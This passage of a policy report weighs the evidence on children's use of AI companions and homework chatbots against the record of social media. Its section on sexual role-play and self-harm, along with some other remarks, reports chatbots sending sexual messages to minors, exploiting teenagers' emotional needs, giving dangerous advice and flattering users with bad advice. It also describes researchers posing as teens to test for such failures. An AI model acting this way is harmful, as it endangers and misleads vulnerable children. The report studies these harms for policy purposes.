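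Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary, but their data can support that only for the AI of 2022. They asked about AI in general, including voice assistants such as Siri, before fluent chatbots came into wide use. Simple voice assistants give a lonely child little to become attached to. The study also covered about half a year, which is a short time to look for effects on development.

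Among the adults in the Western study, loneliness and chatbot use may have reinforced each other, with lonely people turning to chatbots and then becoming a little lonelier. But the evidence that chatbots increased loneliness comes from one question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of social connection on the broader and more stable measure.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether chatbots displace time with other people. At the end of the year, people who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person (β between −0.14 and −0.17), and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Overall, users who were one standard deviation more involved scored less than 0.1 standard deviations lower on well-being, which is a small difference. Its cause is uncertain because the researchers measured time with other people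 only at the end, so someone who lost touch with friends during the year may have turned to Character.AI as a result. Almost 63% of the original participants dropped out, and heavy users were less likely to return than light ones, so the study may have lost many of its most important participants. Statistical corrections can only partly make up for that.

The same study offers some support for the idea that attachment deepens. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were using them more for companionship (β = 0.32) and confiding in them more (β = 0.28) a year later. Yet about a quarter of those who returned for the second survey had stopped using chatbots altogether.

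### Surveys and who seeks out a companion

Most research on young people consists of surveys taken at a single moment. These can show that companion users are lonelier than other people, but not whether the loneliness or the companion use came first. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* warns that in some papers, statistical models that arrange the answers into a causal chain obscure this weakness. The order of the chain is an assumption if everyone answered all the questions on the same day.

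Surveys of adults have linked companion use to both lower and higher well-being. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* which found that people who confided most in their AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use went with higher well-being, most strongly among the lonely. Differences between the products or cultures may explain the conflict. Both results may also show little about the effect of companions. People who confide in a chatbot because their lives are going badly will have low well-being whatever the chatbot does for them.

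The same difficulty applies to adolescents. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* links emotional dependence on AI to anxiety and emotional abuse, but the survey cannot show which came first. Unhappy homes may lead children to use chatbots, as the findings of Kim and colleagues on family relationships also suggest. In another one-off survey, described in PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?*, students' sense of friendship with the chatbot did not predict how much they used it. They seemed to treat it as a way of coping rather than as a friend.

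Surveys are better at testing the stronger version of displacement, in which companions replace friends altogether. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 80% of teenage companion users spent more time with friends than with companions, and only 6% spent more time with companions. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 93% of the 15-to-22-year-olds in the Gallup survey had at least one strong in-person friendship. Since 33% had an AI companion and only 7% lacked such a friendship, at least 79% of the companion users must have had a strong in-person friendship.

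So companions have not replaced friends for most young users, but they may still have taken some of the time those users would have spent with friends. A boy who sees his friends for ten hours a week, but would have seen them for fourteen without his companion, still belongs to the 80%. Researchers could detect this loss only if they knew how he would have spent the other four hours, and he may not know that himself.

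In November 2025, researchers at RAND, a research institute, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. Of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 91.7% found it helpful, according to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026). This is good evidence that young people find chatbots comforting, but weak evidence that the advice is sound. Chatbots tend to flatter users and agree with them, so a girl who asks whether she is right to stop speaking to her sister may be pleased with bad advice.

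### What young users describe

Forum posts can show what attachment is like, which questionnaires rarely do. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) started with 895,600 Reddit posts from 260 communities. They used keywords and then a language model to find posts that teenagers had probably written, and analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 of them.

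The writers said companions comforted them, made them feel recognised, and let them try out identities and rehearse relationships. Some also said they depended on their companions, used them in place of people, and were falling behind at school. Others complained that characters drifted into romantic or sexual behaviour they hadn't wanted. Many of the strongest feelings were about loss, such as when an update changed a character's personality or the service went down. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief, which is further reason to doubt that disclosure alone will protect teenagers.

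The posts cannot show how common any of this is. Namvarpour and colleagues gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or trouble in social life, and they told the language model to look first for signs such as dependence and difficulty stopping. That search would find dependence even if it were rare. People who are content with a companion may also have less reason to write about it. The researchers could not verify anyone's age, although in a test of 1,000 posts the language model was right about 95% of the time when it labelled a post as a teenager's.

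The posts help settle whether dependence happens at all, because young users describe several of the signs that would distinguish it from enthusiasm, including difficulty stopping and harm to schoolwork. The posts also show that losing a companion can hurt. A teenager who grieves when a server fails will probably grieve when a law closes her account, so the dependence that might justify a ban also makes a sudden ban more painful.

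Adults disagree about what to look for in such conversations. Yu and colleagues interviewed a total of 26 parents and experts in developmental psychology about real exchanges between young people and Character.AI's characters. Parents tended to judge an exchange by a single event, such as a mention of suicide or a flirtatious remark. The experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. A parent's alarm at one sexual message is a sensible response to acute harm, but detecting a slow withdrawal from friends requires reading more than one evening's chat.

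The experts also worried that a companion has no facial expressions or tone of voice for a child to learn to read. Both groups still thought companions could help children practice for real relationships and learn about boundaries, if the conversations suited their age. These opinions are informed guesses, because the groups read short extracts and did not follow the young people who wrote them over time.

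### Sexual role-play and self-harm

Evidence of acute harm is easier to obtain. Chat logs such as Juliana Peralta's can show that a product sent a child sexual messages, and researchers don't need a control group or have to wait for the child to grow up to establish this.

Researchers can also pose as teenagers and save the replies. Stanford's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* (2025) describes a study in which chatbots exploited teenagers' emotional needs, often with inappropriate or harmful results. A review by Namvarpour and colleagues cites studies in which sexualised exchanges continued after users said they were minors. Tests like these show how a product responds when someone tries to provoke failures. Most teenagers don't try to, so the tests can't show how often ordinary users get such responses. Companies also change their models often, so a result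 may be out of date within months.

General-purpose assistants have also given children dangerous advice. Williams and Scurrell list a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, and chatbots that advised minors on hiding alcohol and sexual activity. None of these cases required an emotional bond. A company could handle them much as it would any other dangerous fault, by finding the reply and preventing it.

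Crises are harder, because the danger may lie in the whole conversation. A chatbot might pass a test in which a stranger says she is suicidal, yet fail a girl who has been telling it for weeks that nobody likes her. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to study such relationships without involving children. They used software to simulate users of different ages and degrees of vulnerability, and six language models acted as their companions. Each simulated relationship lasted 30 days, for a total of 12,960 days, and the system scored each day from 0 (least safe) to 4 (safest).

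With simulated adolescents, the models scored about 3.2 on average, better than with simulated young adults, but their handling of crises tended to get worse. By day 30, the average score had stayed at or above its first-day level in only 5 of the 18 adolescent crisis trials (28%). This measure counts even slight declines, and a trial that starts with a perfect score cannot improve, so it is a poor guide to how bad the replies became. Because the adolescents were simulated, the results also cannot show how real ones would react. They may suggest that short tests overestimate safety, since the results in this system settled only after about 20 days.

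It is difficult to prove whether validation from chatbots has made real crises worse. Researchers can see from a log that a chatbot agreed with a despairing teenager, but they can't know what she would have done if it had disagreed. Some distressed teenagers may also be alive because a chatbot calmed them down or sent them to a helpline, and their cases don't appear in lawsuits. This uncertainty is a poor excuse for leaving the products as they are, because a chatbot's ability to encourage suicide has no benefit worth keeping. A company can remove that ability without waiting for an estimate of how many deaths it has caused.

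### What is established, probable and unknown

Chatbots have sent sexual and dangerous material to minors. Some young users describe their attachment to a companion as harmful, while others find comfort in one. In experiments, a short session has relieved loneliness. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, reports that dependence and displacement are documented in some groups of users, but finds that nobody has measured how much of either chatbots cause across the population.

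Unhappy adolescents probably turn to AI more than others do, which would explain at least part of the link between companions and loneliness. Heavy use probably also replaces some time with other people. The average effect on adults' well-being over a year appears to be small, but a small average effect can include serious harm to a few people and benefits to others. Based on the logs, validation has probably worsened some crises, though nobody can say how many.

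Researchers do not know whether companions change children's development. None of these studies measured how well children handle quarrels before and after years of confiding in a chatbot, so it remains untested whether companions deprive children of social practice, or make shy children more confident with people by letting them rehearse. Researchers also do not know at what age companions would do the most harm, or whether a teenager who fell behind would catch up after they stopped using one.

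## What homework help does to learning

A chatbot's effect on learning is easier to measure than a companion's effect on friendship. Researchers can let some pupils practise with a chatbot, then give everyone the same test without it. Several teams have done this with schoolchildren, so the evidence on homework help is firmer than the evidence on companions, although the results conflict.

### How better homework can mean less learning

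Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing mental work to something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a calculator. This is usually sensible when people want the result, but homework is meant to give students practice. A teacher sets a 13-year-old the problem 3x + 7 = 22 because working it out, perhaps wrongly at first, prepares her for the next one, not because anyone needs the answer. If a chatbot solves it, her mark goes up but she misses the practice.

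How much a student misses when a chatbot helps her solve an equation depends on whether it gives answers or hints. If it tells her that x = 5 and shows two lines of working, she can copy them without reading. For a hint, it might ask what she could do to both sides to get rid of the 7, so she still has to decide to subtract. If she makes a mistake, the next hint can start from it, which a textbook cannot do.

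Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of research, reports that students who skip this struggle can remember less and reason less well, especially when they use general-purpose chatbots without safeguards. Microsoft sells AI to schools, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem. In an interview with FutureEd about a June 2026 working paper on maths word problems, the researcher Rismanchian called the habit "cognitive surrender" and worried that it might also be happening in writing and science.

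Offloading can help, however, if students spend the time they save on something more useful. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in a supervised room, some with AI and some without. The AI group scored higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. The gains lasted among those who used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. Students seem to have chosen how to use it, so this difference may partly reflect the kind of student who asks AI for explanations.

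### The experiment in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) provides the best-known evidence that chatbots can reduce learning. In the autumn of 2023, the researchers ran four 90-minute maths sessions with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised problems and sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

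The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only in how students practiced. Control classes used their textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

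The preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that the control group averaged 28 out of 100 on practice problems, against 42 with GPT Base (48% higher) and 65 with GPT Tutor (127% higher). On the exam, the control group averaged 32 and the GPT Base group 27. That is 17% lower, but the gap is only about 0.2 standard deviations, which is less dramatic than the percentage sounds. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group, with a margin of error from roughly three points worse to two points better. GPT Tutor's hints prevented the loss, but they produced no detectable gain in learning, even though practice scores more than doubled.

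Pupils' reliance on GPT Base as a crutch is a more likely explanation for their low exam scores than the chatbot's mistakes. They most often asked it, "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. If its mistakes had caused the low scores, pupils should have done worst on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found little sign of this. GPT Base's faulty reasoning hurt practice scores badly but had no clear further effect on the exam. This analysis matters because comparing GPT Base with GPT Tutor cannot show which safeguard helped, since GPT Tutor had both the correct solutions and an instruction to give hints.

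Pupils who used GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the control group when they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. A pupil who judges her progress by homework done with AI help will make the same mistake.

GPT-4 is an old model, and current models rarely make mistakes in school maths. Better models are less likely to mislead pupils, but they make copying more rewarding, and a teacher who sees consistently correct homework has less reason to suspect a problem. The exam also came at the end of the same session, so it measured what pupils had gained from that practice, not what they would remember months later. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that the team had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions and that long-term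 effects need much more study.

### The 2026 trials

Later trials used newer models and ran for weeks or years. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) announced the most encouraging result for children. According to Google's technical report, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the trial covered 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 classes. Half the classes used the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini chatbot in some of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Scores in those classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The uncertainty range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis in advance and hired an outside organisation to write and run the tests.

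*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils with low maths scores in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some grades used Khan Academy, a website with maths exercises, and its chatbot Khanmigo, which coaches pupils without giving answers. Other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other software. The Khan Academy group gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per school year. Pupils gain about as much from Khan Academy without the chatbot, so Khanmigo may have added nothing.

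The worst result comes from a study of adults. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would offer an AI study assistant, in a trial with 2,379 students. Comparing classes in the same course, they found that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online coursework by 0.90. Across all courses, the fall in grades was 0.29 and not statistically significant by the usual standard.

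| Trial | Who took part | What the chatbot did | How much they used it | Effect on learning (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Grades 9–11, Turkey | Gave answers on request | Four supervised sessions | About −0.2 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Grades 9–11, Turkey | Gave hints | Four supervised sessions | About 0 |
| Google | Grades 7–8, Sierra Leone | Mostly asked guiding questions | About 15 hours on average | +0.26 |
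| Oreopoulos and Low | Grades 6–8, United States | Gave hints | Typical pupil wrote to it on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 a year, including the exercises |
| Liu and colleagues | Undergraduates, United States | Gave direct answers in most classes | About 15% ever used it | −0.37 (course grades) |

The Maryland figure is hard to take at face value. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of the students with access opened the assistant, and about 40% of those did so just once. If the whole fall came from harm to the students who used it, each would have had to lose roughly 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Something else probably explains much of the fall. With only 30 instructors, chance differences in how they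 taught or graded could matter a great deal. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, Palmer (2026) reports that students could also use other AI tools, and quotes the university's provost as saying that the study produced no "clear findings".

### What could explain the split

Whether pupils used the chatbot at all explains much of the difference. In Tennessee, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy made the chatbot open automatically in January 2026, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it. According to Chalkbeat, the founder of Khan Academy has called the chatbot a "non-event" for most students.

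Younger children may need even more encouragement. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading platform in American elementary schools. Nearly half the children meant to use it alone never did, despite having time set aside, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Adults who sat with children to keep them engaged added one to four minutes, but Oreopoulos and Low note that achievement did not rise.

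The teachers in Sierra Leone set the aims of each lesson, wrote opening questions for Gemini, put pupils in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Only 5% of conversations focused on getting direct answers. Because the trial tested Gemini and this way of teaching together, some of the gain may have come from the pair work and discussions. The trial also took place where qualified teachers are scarce, so the chatbot may have helped more than it would in a well-staffed school.

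Other studies support involving teachers. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in five British secondary schools, human tutors checked the AI's messages before pupils saw them and approved the vast majority unchanged. Those pupils did at least as well as pupils who had only human tutors. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations on exams that students mostly sat in person with pen and paper. In Arizona, teachers chose the problems for a maths tutor called Goblins. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the half of the 6,000 pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less, though the pupils who practised more may simply have been more motivated.

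The design of the chatbot also matters, though the evidence doesn't always favour restrictions. Khanmigo withheld answers and still achieved little. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found the most promising results on a delayed test when AI help was part of a routine that kept pupils practising until they had mastered a skill, although the gains were only marginally significant. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that 334 university students learned more with an AI tutor than with a textbook alone (0.23 standard deviations), and that those with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read by themselves first. These students were preparing for an exam that rewarded good results, so they had a reason to use the tutor to learn. A 14-year-old who wants to finish her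 homework quickly may use it just to get the answers.

Age might explain that contrast but not the whole split, since university students had some of the best results and some of the worst. None of these trials gave the same chatbot to children and adults. The primary school trials mostly show that children ignore a tutor when they are free to, so they are little help in predicting what would happen if a 9-year-old let a chatbot write all her stories.

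Average effects also conceal differences between pupils, and chatbots may do least for those whom supporters most hope to help. In Sierra Leone, stronger pupils benefited more. If the pattern held across the whole range, a pupil about 1.3 standard deviations below average would have gained nothing. In Maryland, the estimated losses were more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university.

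### Limits that schools and governments have set

China has one of the clearest national limits. Its Ministry of Education's 2025 guidelines tell schools not to let primary pupils use open-ended generative AI on their own, though teachers may use it with them in class. Older pupils have more freedom but may not hand in AI-generated text as their own homework. The rule for primary schools separates supervised from unsupervised use, which fits the results from Sierra Leone, but the ministry issued it before those results existed.

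American states have mostly let schools decide what AI use to allow. Ohio required every public school district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, and Tennessee passed a similar requirement in 2024, but such laws don't tell districts what the policy should allow. State laws on AI companions have other aims, and a chatbot could meet their common requirements and still write a pupil's essay. New York's law may also cover tutoring tools, depending on its wording.

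Local rules vary and change quickly. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and lifted the block within months. Chalkbeat reported that shortly before classes resumed in September 2026, city officials were still considering whether and how to use AI in teaching. LA School Report describes a district that is trying to limit screen time and that tells teachers extra help for struggling pupils "has to come from a human teacher". The University of Maryland has delayed offering its assistant to all students.

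### Whether the state should restrict homework help

The evidence that chatbots can harm children's learning is stronger than the evidence that companions harm their development, because the Turkish experiment was randomised and its participants were school-aged. Even so, the paternalistic case for government restriction is weaker for homework help than for companions.

Pupils misjudge the risk of using a chatbot for homework, even though they mostly make that decision calmly. The Turkish pupils could not tell what they were losing, though a short test without the chatbot would have shown them. A boy who confides in a companion has no similar way to test whether he is getting worse at friendship.

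The harm also seems easier to reverse. A pupil who copied her way through a topic can still learn it a month later if someone notices. Copying is more worrying for basic skills, because a child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra, and years of copying could leave gaps that schools don't have time to fill. The trials described here were too short, or involved too little chatbot use, to test this.

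Parents may not be able to prevent the harm alone, but teachers can help because they set the work, and they don't need companies to check anyone's age. A teacher can move essays into the classroom, give more weight to unaided tests, or ask pupils to explain their answers. The teacher can also allow a chatbot for a history project but forbid it for algebra, and change the rules the next term. If a boy has a hint-only chatbot on his school laptop but gets the answers from ChatGPT on his phone, the next classroom test is likely to show it.

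A law would be much blunter. A chatbot cannot reliably tell homework from curiosity, so a ban on chatbots doing homework would either fail or block ordinary questions. It would also apply to the many teenagers who use chatbots for schoolwork only occasionally. How much pupils would lose under a ban depends on the alternative. The Tennessee pupils might have lost little, since exercises without AI work about as well, but those in Sierra Leone might have lost a good deal.

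One objection to relying on school rules is that a pupil's protection would vary with whether her district has a sensible policy and her teacher has time to enforce it. Public schools are also part of the state, so their rules can be paternalistic too. But a rule about an assignment leaves a pupil free to ask a chatbot whatever she likes afterwards, and a school can correct a mistake faster than a legislature.

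The state can deal with some of the unevenness without deciding how every pupil may study. It could require districts to have a policy, pay for trials that last several years, and require companies that sell tutoring chatbots to schools to show how pupils perform after they stop using the chatbot. Practice scores should not count as evidence, because in Turkey they rose even where learning fell.

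The case for a firmer limit is strongest in primary schools, where children are learning to read, write and calculate and are least able to judge what they are giving up. They would lose little under a rule like China's if a teacher could still use the chatbot with them. However, such a rule rests more on caution than on evidence, and a school could adopt it without a national law. Governments would have better grounds to go further if long trials found that pupils' unaided results kept falling even in schools that had changed their homework and tests.

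## Social media as an uncontrolled experiment on children

Many people who want early limits on chatbots point to social media. They argue that governments let companies release it to a generation of children, found out about the damage afterwards, and should not repeat the mistake. The argument depends on whether social media harmed children and on how similar chatbots are to it.

### Who made the charge, and what it means

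The best-known critic is Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University. Haidt's *Social Media* lists a 2021 essay called "The Dangerous Experiment on Teen Girls". According to Columbia Journalism Review, Haidt's 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* describes giving young people smartphones as "the largest uncontrolled experiment humanity has ever performed on its own children". Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, had made the same comparison in 2023, warning that children "have become unknowing participants in a decadeslong experiment", as quoted in The San Juan Daily Star. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, repeat the charge and conclude that it is time to end the experiment.

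In a proper experiment, researchers try a treatment on a few people before giving it to many. They compare those people with others who don't get it, obtain informed consent, decide beforehand what would make them stop, and let other scientists check the data. Critics say social media companies did none of this. A 12-year-old who opened an Instagram account in 2012 may have accepted the terms of service, but nobody could have told her or her parents how years of use would affect her.

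Television and video games also spread among children without trials, so most of the charge applies to any popular new product. The complaint about data is more specific to social media, because the companies could measure how their products affected users and keep the results to themselves. *Mountains of Evidence*, a post in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, describes a catalogue of 31 internal studies by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that became public only through leaks and lawsuits.

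In one of these studies, a 2020 experiment, Meta asked a randomly selected group of users to deactivate Facebook for a week. According to Meta's summary, those who did so reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta called off further work, dismissing the findings as "tainted" by hostile media coverage, and the public learned of them only in November 2025. The objection was reasonable, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, but Meta could have published it along with the findings.

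### The argument from precedent

The case for treating chatbots as the next social media runs as follows:

1. Social media reached children untested.
2. It harmed them.
3. People recognised the harm too late to prevent it.
4. Chatbots resemble social media in the relevant ways.
5. So governments should restrict children's use of chatbots first and study the effects afterwards.

Few people dispute that social media reached children untested. In 2024, Surgeon General Vivek Murthy said parents had "no assurance that trusted experts have investigated" whether the platforms were safe, according to Popular Science's *Like cigarettes and alcohol, Surgeon General says social media needs warning labels*. A year earlier, his office had contrasted social media with toys, which the United States regulates to protect children (Fortune, 2023).

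Facebook's early history is a partial exception. The site spread to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, as it might have in a controlled experiment, so for a while some students had it and others didn't. But nobody planned the release as a test of students' mental health, and economists didn't use it as one until many years later.

### The evidence of harm

Haidt's case starts with trends in young people's well-being. Columbia Journalism Review reports that rates of depression and anxiety among young people in the United States rose by more than 50% in the decade after 2010. Haidt and Rausch add that life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. Social media is only one possible explanation. In a post on After Babel, Haidt also blames the overprotection of children that began in the 1990s and says the decline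 is "not a one-factor story". The psychologist Chris Ferguson doubts that there is a crisis. He told Fortune (2024) that teenage suicide rates have stayed largely constant worldwide, and called the Surgeon General's warnings a "moral panic".

Haidt and Rausch treat what caused these trends and whether ordinary use of social media is safe as separate questions. The evidence on safety is more useful to legislators dealing with chatbots, because a product can be unsafe without having caused a national crisis.

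Some of the best evidence comes from Facebook's gradual spread through colleges. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook and colleges that didn't have it yet. If depression rises on one campus when Facebook arrives and stays level on the other, Facebook is a likely cause. The rollout was associated with a 9% increase in depression and a 12% increase in anxiety, according to the Surgeon General's figures in Daily Citizen's *Surgeon General Recommends Warning on Social Media Platforms*. Overall, students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations. However, these were college students using a version of Facebook with no like button or smartphone app, so the study is better evidence that an online network can harm people than evidence of how TikTok affects 13-year-olds.

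Sceptics point to very small correlations. In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three large surveys and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being, or a correlation of about 0.06. A review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being. The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that when studies find a link over time, it suggests that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently.

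Haidt and Rausch reply that these averages mix too many things. Orben and Przybylski counted all digital technology, and Hancock's overall measure combined depression with quite different outcomes, such as social well-being. The correlations in Hancock's review were 0.18 for anxiety alone and 0.13 for depression alone. The association looks stronger among heavy users. Yvonne Kelly and colleagues studied 10,904 British 14-year-olds and found that those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who spent less than one.

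A doubled risk and a small correlation can both be true. If one teenager in five is a heavy user, and 20% of heavy users are depressed compared with 10% of other teenagers, the correlation between heavy use and depression is only about 0.12. So the two camps may be describing the same facts, and a small correlation does not prove that heavy users are safe. Neither the doubled risk nor the correlation shows whether heavy use causes depression.

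Studies that follow the same adolescents over time should help to settle this. Haidt and Rausch cite one of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which heavy social media use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression. They also argue that the three studies Odgers cites do not support her reading, though they accept that some research finds effects in both directions.

Trials can test causation directly. In *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2025) describe the largest so far, which they ran with colleagues on about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 US election. Some users deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the comparison group for one week. Allcott and colleagues had run a smaller trial before the 2018 midterm elections, in which people gave up Facebook for four weeks. Ferguson has reviewed such trials, but Haidt and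 Rausch prefer a competing review.

| Study | Who took part | What changed | Effect on mental health or well-being (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | US college students | Facebook arrived, 2004–06 | 0.085 worse |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2018 | US Facebook users | Four weeks without Facebook | 0.09 better |
| Allcott and Gentzkow, 2020 | US Facebook users | Six weeks without Facebook | 0.06 better |
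| Allcott and Gentzkow, 2020 | US Instagram users | Six weeks without Instagram | 0.04 better |
| Ferguson's review | 27 studies | Less or no social media | 0.09 better, not statistically significant |
| Review preferred by Haidt and Rausch | 32 trials, 5,544 people | Less or no social media | 0.19 better for depression, 0.28 for anxiety |

Part of the gap between the reviews comes from how long people stayed off social media. When other researchers reanalysed the studies in Ferguson's review, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse by 0.18 standard deviations, and longer breaks made them feel better by 0.16. A short break may cause something like withdrawal. But the largest trial lasted six weeks and still found much smaller effects than the more favourable review. Effects in small trials may be inflated because researchers are more likely to publish striking results, and because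 some of these trials recruited people who were already distressed.

Haidt and Rausch argue that even effects of this size matter across a population. From an average gain in well-being of 0.22 standard deviations, they estimate that two weeks of reduced use would cut clinical depression among young adults by about a third. The estimated drop is this large because many people with depression score close to the cut-off, so a small improvement would move them past it. The estimate assumes that everyone gains equally and that volunteers in short trials resemble everyone else. If the average gain were 0.06 standard deviations, as in the largest trial, the same method would give a drop of only about a tenth.

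None of these trials tested the effects of years of use during puberty, which is what most worries critics. Nearly all the participants were adults or close to it. They also left social media while their friends stayed on it, so the trials may underestimate the effect of a whole school leaving together.

The direct harms are much clearer. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the past week. In 2022, Snapchat was receiving about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's sexual images. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents experience direct harms every year. Social media has certainly harmed many children, and it has probably worsened the mental health of some heavy users. Its average effect appears small, and how much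 it contributed to the trends since 2010 remains unsettled.

### What the courts added

Juries heard some of this evidence in 2026. On March 24, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children. The next day, according to After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. She won a combined $6 million. EPIC, a privacy organisation, reports that the New Mexico case led to a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta in August.

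These verdicts are weak evidence about average effects. The Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether harm to one person was more likely than not. A company can also mislead parents about a product that does not harm most children. The verdicts matter more for the evidence the jurors saw, including internal documents about how the companies designed their products.

On August 26, Meta settled the largest case before a verdict, agreeing to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to about $17 billion while admitting no wrongdoing (Jackson, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, 2026). The four states whose claims had gone to trial were seeking roughly $200 billion, according to AEI, a think tank. Under the settlement, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent can lift either one (California Attorney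 General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Meta may have judged the terms cheaper than the risk of losing, so the settlement is poor evidence of whether its platforms harm children.

### Whether people recognised the harm too late

If social media did harm children, governments were slow to respond. Braghieri and colleagues published their study in 2022, about 16 years after Facebook finished spreading through the colleges. The results of Meta's own 2020 experiment took five years to become public. Australia introduced the first national age limit in December 2025, when someone who had been 13 in 2012 was 26.

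The lesson for chatbots depends on why governments delayed acting on social media. Critics of the companies blame secrecy, while sceptics would say that governments waited because the evidence was weak. On either account, nobody in 2010 had the evidence needed to support a ban. Earlier access to the companies' data could have supplied some of it, and might have shown which children were at risk and which features were harmful.

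Governments have reacted faster to chatbots than they did to social media. States have passed at least twelve laws on companions in under four years. Chat logs also exposed sexual messages and advice on self-harm early, so the long delay seen with social media has not recurred for those harms. It could still recur for gradual effects on children's development.

### How far chatbots resemble social media

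Haidt and Rausch quote an internal Meta email that gives the company's overall goal as "total teen time spent". Chatbot companies that depend on advertising or subscriptions have much the same incentive. Social media shows how far companies may pursue it when outsiders cannot see what they are doing.

Network effects are the most important difference. They make a product more valuable to each person as more people use it, which can trap users. Haidt and Rausch describe a 2023 study led by Leonardo Bursztyn in which American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When asked to suppose that most others on campus would give up the apps too, the students would, on average, have paid for everyone to leave.

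This trap is probably the best argument for a legal age limit on social media, because a family that acts alone cuts its child off from her friends. Quitting an AI companion doesn't have that effect. A boy who deletes Character.AI may miss a character, but he can still read the group chat where his classmates plan the weekend. His parents don't need a law that makes the whole class quit together, though they may need help finding out about the app and keeping it off his devices.

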